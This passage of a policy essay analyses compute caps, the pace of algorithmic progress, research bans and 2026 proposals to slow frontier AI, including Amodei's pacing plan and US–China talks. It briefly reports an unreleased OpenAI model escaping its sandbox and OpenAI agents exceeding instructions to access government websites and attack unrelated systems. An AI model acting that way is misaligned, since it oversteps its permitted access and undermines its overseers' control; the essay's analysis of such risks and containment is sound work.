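*T* = ln *X* / ln *k*

years. The table shows how long the cap would last.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | *X* = 10 | *X* = 1,000 | *X* = 1 million |
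|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years |
| 50-fold | 0.6 years | 1.8 years | 3.5 years |

MIRI's limit is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, but it would last only three years longer if the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability fell tenfold a year. For a thousandfold margin to last 30 years, the computing power needed could fall by no more than about 21% a year.

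Nobody knows *X*, and MIRI admits that its limit is a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence. The human brain gives some reason for concern. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, the same number as the limit. This doesn't show that 10^24 FLOP is enough, because evolution gave the brain a head start that a new AI model lacks. But people learn from far less data than today's models do, and Scher and colleagues take this as a sign that much more efficient algorithms are possible.

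### How fast training gets cheaper

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the price of getting answers from a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This differs from *k*, which measures the computing needed to train a model. If *k* were also 13, a margin of 1,000 would last only 2.7 years.

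Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or competition forces companies to accept lower profits. A developer can cut them further by using a large model to teach a small one, which is cheaper to run, but someone still has to train the large model first. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tried to isolate the effect of better algorithms. It looked at open models, whose prices stay close to cost because any company can offer them, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that this left an improvement of about threefold a year, which applies to running models rather than training them.

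Estimates of how quickly AI training becomes more efficient vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold overall and ninefold among leading models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 16-fold or 60-fold from the same data, depending on how it averages the results for different levels of capability.

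Anson Ho reviews such estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and settles on about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This is probably the best current estimate, since it draws on many studies and allows for the later stages of training that most of those studies miss. Ho still calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", partly because companies often don't reveal how much computing they use. Across Ho's range, a 1,000-fold margin could last from under two years to ten.

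A cap might itself slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some algorithms help far more in large training runs than in small ones. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Part of the measured progress may come from running the same algorithms at a larger scale, which a cap would prevent. Researchers would also find it harder to discover such algorithms, because they have to test them at many scales, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains. But the first paper's experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's limit. Much of the progress also comes from better data, which developers could keep improving under a cap.

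### Lowering the cap

The agency could respond by lowering the cap every year. Aguirre proposed his cap in March 2025. To be equally strict in December 2026, it would have to be about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP if the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, or 2 × 10^25 if it falls tenfold. The second figure is well below what the largest models have already used. Companies that had built data centres for bigger runs would lose much of their investment, and each further cut would give them another reason to lobby against the agency.

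Inspectors would also have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. At first this would hardly affect ordinary computing, since very few individuals own 16 H100s, but the draft treaty would require monitoring of every supercomputer, including those that forecast the weather. If the computing needed for a dangerous system fell tenfold a year and the size limit fell with it, the limit would drop below two H100s after one year. At threefold a year, this would take two years. If a good gaming card is a fifth as fast as an H100, single cards would exceed the limit after about two years at the faster rate and four at the slower.

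Governments would then have to register or lock home computers, and a student who wanted to train a small model might need a permit. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible and consider it wrong in any case. Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that a cap would not be useful for very long if efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year, as it had in image recognition. Ho's best guess for *k* is four times that figure.

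### Restricting research

The draft treaty tries to slow the fall itself by restricting research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned parts of this research. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Peter Barnett thinks some such restrictions are probably necessary for restraint to last more than a few months.

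Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred of them are critical to the most advanced models. Officials could interview these people and track where they worked. After the Cold War, an international centre paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. To control them all, a government would need wide powers over what people study and publish, which would bring back some of the dangers of Bostrom's preventive policing. The ban on better chips would also hold back useful applications that rely on them.

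Even a successful ban could fail suddenly. The invention of the transformer cut the computing needed for a given capability about sevenfold. If research bans had reduced *k* to 1.26, so that a margin of 1,000 could last 30 years, one secret discovery as large as the transformer would shorten that period by more than eight years.

AI that can do any remote job would make the research ban harder to enforce, because it could do the banned research itself. Officials can interview researchers, but they would also have to check what millions of AI systems were working on. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to make this a serious problem. Agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen sharply since then. The ban would be much easier to enforce if it started before such AI existed.

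### Using the time to make AI safe

Aguirre accepts that the cap will get harder to maintain, but argues that the delay would still be valuable because researchers could use it to learn how to control more capable systems. Jones's model can justify a ten-year delay, but a fixed cap would last that long only if *X* were about 59,000 at a threefold yearly fall, or ten billion at a tenfold yearly fall. Without repeated cuts to the cap or limits on research, the delay would probably be much shorter than ten years.

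Researchers would also have to work mostly with models no more capable than those that existed when the cap began. The draft treaty allows exceptions for safety tests, but some problems may appear only in stronger systems. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially and still be too short. They would lift the limits only after years of successful research on controlling AI, and after governments had dealt with misuse.

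The delay would do less harm if existing and specialised AI could provide most of the benefits. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. Aguirre cites the economist Michael Webb, who thinks models of GPT-4's size could support 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" if developers kept refining them. If Webb is right, a cap would give up less income than its opponents fear, but it would also do less to keep growth moderate. Aguirre admits that some cures would take longer, and such delays count heavily in Jones's model.

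Both plans are meant to be temporary. If researchers learned to build superintelligence safely, governments could lift the cap, and firms could then use far more capable AI with all the chips they could buy. In that case, the cap would have prevented a collapse but only delayed any explosive growth that such AI made possible.

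## The proposals of 2026 to slow AI development

No government has imposed a cap like Aguirre's or MIRI's. But in 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI began asking for limits on their own work, and two of them briefly held some of it back. Most of these efforts were meant to make fast change safer, and few would keep growth moderate.

### A letter and two pauses

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on the first day. The letter now has 1,171, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

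The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option of slowing down later, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down now, so the letter sets no limit or date and names no enforcer. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing such tools themselves before the government got involved.

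Three weeks later OpenAI did slow down alone. After an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing, the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

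In early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears* that agreement might be hard to reach. But on 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

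OpenAI paused for a second time later that month, after its agents exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company stopped training its most advanced models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

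The training pause lasted eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI now runs its most advanced training without live internet access, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These repairs are useful, and they show that OpenAI paused so that it could go on building more capable models with better containment. OpenAI alone decided when to stop and restart, and its pause did not bind anyone else.

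### Amodei's plan

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

He thinks a pause in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn from them how a dangerous system might behave. Researchers can learn this from current models, so they could now use extra time well. He hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability.

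On 30 November he turned this into an outline for a federal law, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, meaning those with the most capable models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
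- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine the models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, much as supervisors do in banks.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- Models above certain levels of capability could not go into training or use unless safety and security had improved to match.

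Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to a control rod that slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, the nonprofit that measures AI's time horizons, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This finding makes the need for a wait easier to see.

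A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was necessary. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is also open to limiting the computing power companies use for AI research. Amodei prefers to block unsafe training, because a company could then earn permission to continue by making its models safer.

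Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making AI more capable, though it may use it for safety work. It also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

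### How far the plan is from strict regulation

Amodei opposes a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI could do enormous good, and he believes developers can make it safe. His plan would be binding, but it would not count as strict regulation, which also has to hold capability or output well below what is possible.

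Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of a wait after every new AI model. They used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*. In their model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay keeps growing at the same rate, a 90-day wait would add about six months, and a full year's delay would require a wait of about six months.

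If output grows by 3% a year until superintelligence arrives and by 30% a year afterwards, delaying the arrival by *T* years leaves output at every date after it at (1.03/1.30)^*T* of what it would have been without the delay.

| Measure | Delay | Loss of output at any later date |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 37 days | 2% |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 8% |
| 90-day wait | About 6 months | 11% |
| Amodei's hoped-for gain in time | 1 to 2 years | 21–37% |
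| Growth held to 3% for a decade | 10 years | 90% |

None of the waits would make growth slower once it began. The waiting period therefore isn't designed to produce a moderate path, and it would hardly affect an economy where AI could already do any remote job.

The last of the five parts could be much stricter. It requires safety to keep up with capabilities, so it would block more capable models until researchers could show that those models were safe. Amodei expects researchers to succeed, so he sees the rule as a reason to do the work. Someone who shares Christiano's doubts about current safety methods might expect it to stop progress for years. The rule's strictness depends on where regulators set the levels and what evidence they accept.

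Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something similar on the same day. They want shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Companies could exceed these limits only after proving that their safeguards work. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes their warning that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if its makers have aligned it perfectly. Such a limit might delay superintelligence for a long time, but firms could still run millions of copies of systems just below the limit. In Cunningham's example, those copies are enough for explosive growth once robots can do physical work.

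Some critics think Amodei's plan is far too weak. After the September essay, Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revises the 50 to 85 and says he would stop the car. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports several of the proposed rules but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for a company racing to build superintelligence.

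### Christiano's pause

Christiano, who gives roughly even odds of an AI takeover within three years if development continues at full speed, goes further than Amodei. He wants the leading companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Patel explains that security comes first because, if China could steal a superintelligence while an American company was still building it, the company could no longer risk slowing down, even if it saw its models going wrong. Mowshowitz understands the proposal as a pause that lasts until alignment is ready too.

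The end of this pause would depend on results, so it might last months or many years. Companies would have to enforce it on themselves unless governments stepped in, and outsiders would find it harder to check than a compute cap.

A pause on algorithms would also let AI keep improving through added computing power. The computing power used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year, and Ho estimates that better algorithms and data contribute another tenfold, making fiftyfold in total. If companies stopped improving algorithms and data but kept adding computing power at the same rate, progress that now takes one year would take about 2.4 years. That is a much bigger slowdown than a 60-day wait would bring, though Ho's estimate is very uncertain.

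Christiano's aim is still a safer route to superintelligence. But the pause would also make a compute cap last longer if companies kept to it after AI could do any remote job.

### Talks between the United States and China

A pause by American companies would not bind China, and the American and Chinese governments have so far agreed on very little that would bind it. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomes the channel, which he calls a hotline.

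The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, as Voice of America reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

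Nothing in these accounts limits what either country may train or use, and no agency would enforce the arrangement. The hotline could still stop an accident from turning into a war, and officials who have dealt with each other over incidents may find it easier to negotiate limits later. That can take years, as it did for the United States and the Soviet Union, which set up their hotline in 1963 and first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972.

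Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that people must always control AI. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed the call. Taken literally, the principle would allow explosive growth, since people could stay in control of a very fast-growing economy.

### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He argues that big companies can afford the fixed cost of testing, especially if they sell only one family of models, but that firms making many small custom models cannot.

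The usual reply is that the rules would cover only companies near the frontier. That protects small firms but exempts smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, which safety campaigners have long worried about. Lawmakers can't fully answer both complaints, but they could set the threshold by what a model can do, so that a small firm would face the rules only if its model was dangerous.

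The waiting period is also an odd choice for a company trying to protect its lead. It applies to whoever trains a significantly more capable model, so it gives rivals time to catch up. Expensive tests and licences would do more to keep competitors out, and Sacks's criticism is stronger against those.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, worries about self-interest and doubts that the AI industry should police itself. He agrees that a race for market share and investors' money is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, and grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei wrote his September essay. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Their objection is a reason for Congress to write the rules independently and for regulators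 to employ their own experts, rather than a reason to do without rules.

### The benefits that delay forgoes

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, objects to slowing AI because it would delay the benefits. Amodei takes this objection seriously. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence would halve the death rate, as in one of Jones's examples, each year of delay would lead to about 31 million more deaths, and the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait would lead to nearly 11 million. But the world has about 8.2 billion people, so the 126-day delay would save as many lives on average if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.13 percentage points. A two-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.8 points.

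Those reductions are small compared with the risks that Christiano and many others fear. The calculation also leaves out future generations and that many of those who die each year are old, both of which favour delay. It leaves out other benefits of AI, such as higher incomes for the poor, which count against delay. On these numbers, anyone who puts the total risk below 0.1% should oppose even the short delay. Otherwise the answer depends mostly on whether researchers would use the time to make AI safer, since a delay would lead to just as many deaths if they didn't.

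### Rivals and the case for a treaty

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart from each other, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If the United States slowed by 126 days and China did not slow, that 6 to 12 month lead would shrink to 2 to 8 months. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would eliminate the lead.

He would protect the lead with stricter controls on exports to China, including those in the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. China would also slow down somewhat if its companies depend on copying or stealing American advances. The better security that Christiano demands would therefore protect the lead and make it safer to give up some of it by slowing down.

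However, export controls could make a treaty harder to negotiate. In November Patel brought together Kokotajlo and Erdil, who thinks runaway AI progress is much less likely than Kokotajlo does. They agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will eventually need a global treaty on superintelligence, and that the world needs a serious plan whichever of them is right about the odds.

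They differ on when to slow down. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. One reason, from a line in the discussion that Patel chose as the episode's subtitle, is that "if we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A government that halted AI before most voters saw the danger might quickly lose their support and find it harder to impose a second halt. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. If he is right, companies might no longer be able to stop safely by the time voters are convinced.

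Erdil and Kokotajlo could both support governments starting now to build the means to inspect data centres and verify a halt, without yet deciding when to use them. The signatories of the July letter asked for much the same thing. This preparation would reduce growth only slightly if Erdil is right, and it could save years of negotiation if Kokotajlo is.

### What the pauses show about durability

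One of OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and the other eleven days. Anthropic is postponing a single training run by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in such a close race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). At their recent pace, METR's time horizons would rise by about 27% in six weeks.

These episodes count against the simplest form of the incentive argument, which implies that no company in a race ever slows down. Two of the leaders slowed down without any law requiring it. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of its announcement, so investors did not obviously punish it, though many things can move a share price in one morning.

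But a pause of weeks doesn't test whether companies would keep to a limit for decades. OpenAI could expect to resume before its rivals had gained much, and it stopped in response to specific failures that engineers could fix. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait while recommending 60 to 90 days for everyone, and The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure to keep up and satisfy investors. Amodei says that only a law can make every company comply. The companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House at the end of September, but according to VandeHei and Allen, there were still no new laws or real enforcement by early December.

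### The new Congress

A law is more likely in 2027 than it was in 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, after a campaign in which many voters turned against AI and data centres. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority. Politicians of both parties have also grown impatient with the people asking for rules. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) reports that lawmakers and White House officials increasingly see AI's leaders as a political liability.

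The main obstacle is President Trump, who said in September that AI needed no regulation. Sacks has also rejected Amodei's plan outright. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) says strong legislation is much more likely than before but would still need Trump's signature. If he vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to override him, which would require many Republican votes.

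Congress will also have to decide whether a federal law should replace state laws on AI. Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had obeyed every rule. States could then set stricter limits on AI companies without waiting for Congress, but a single state can't keep the world's growth moderate.
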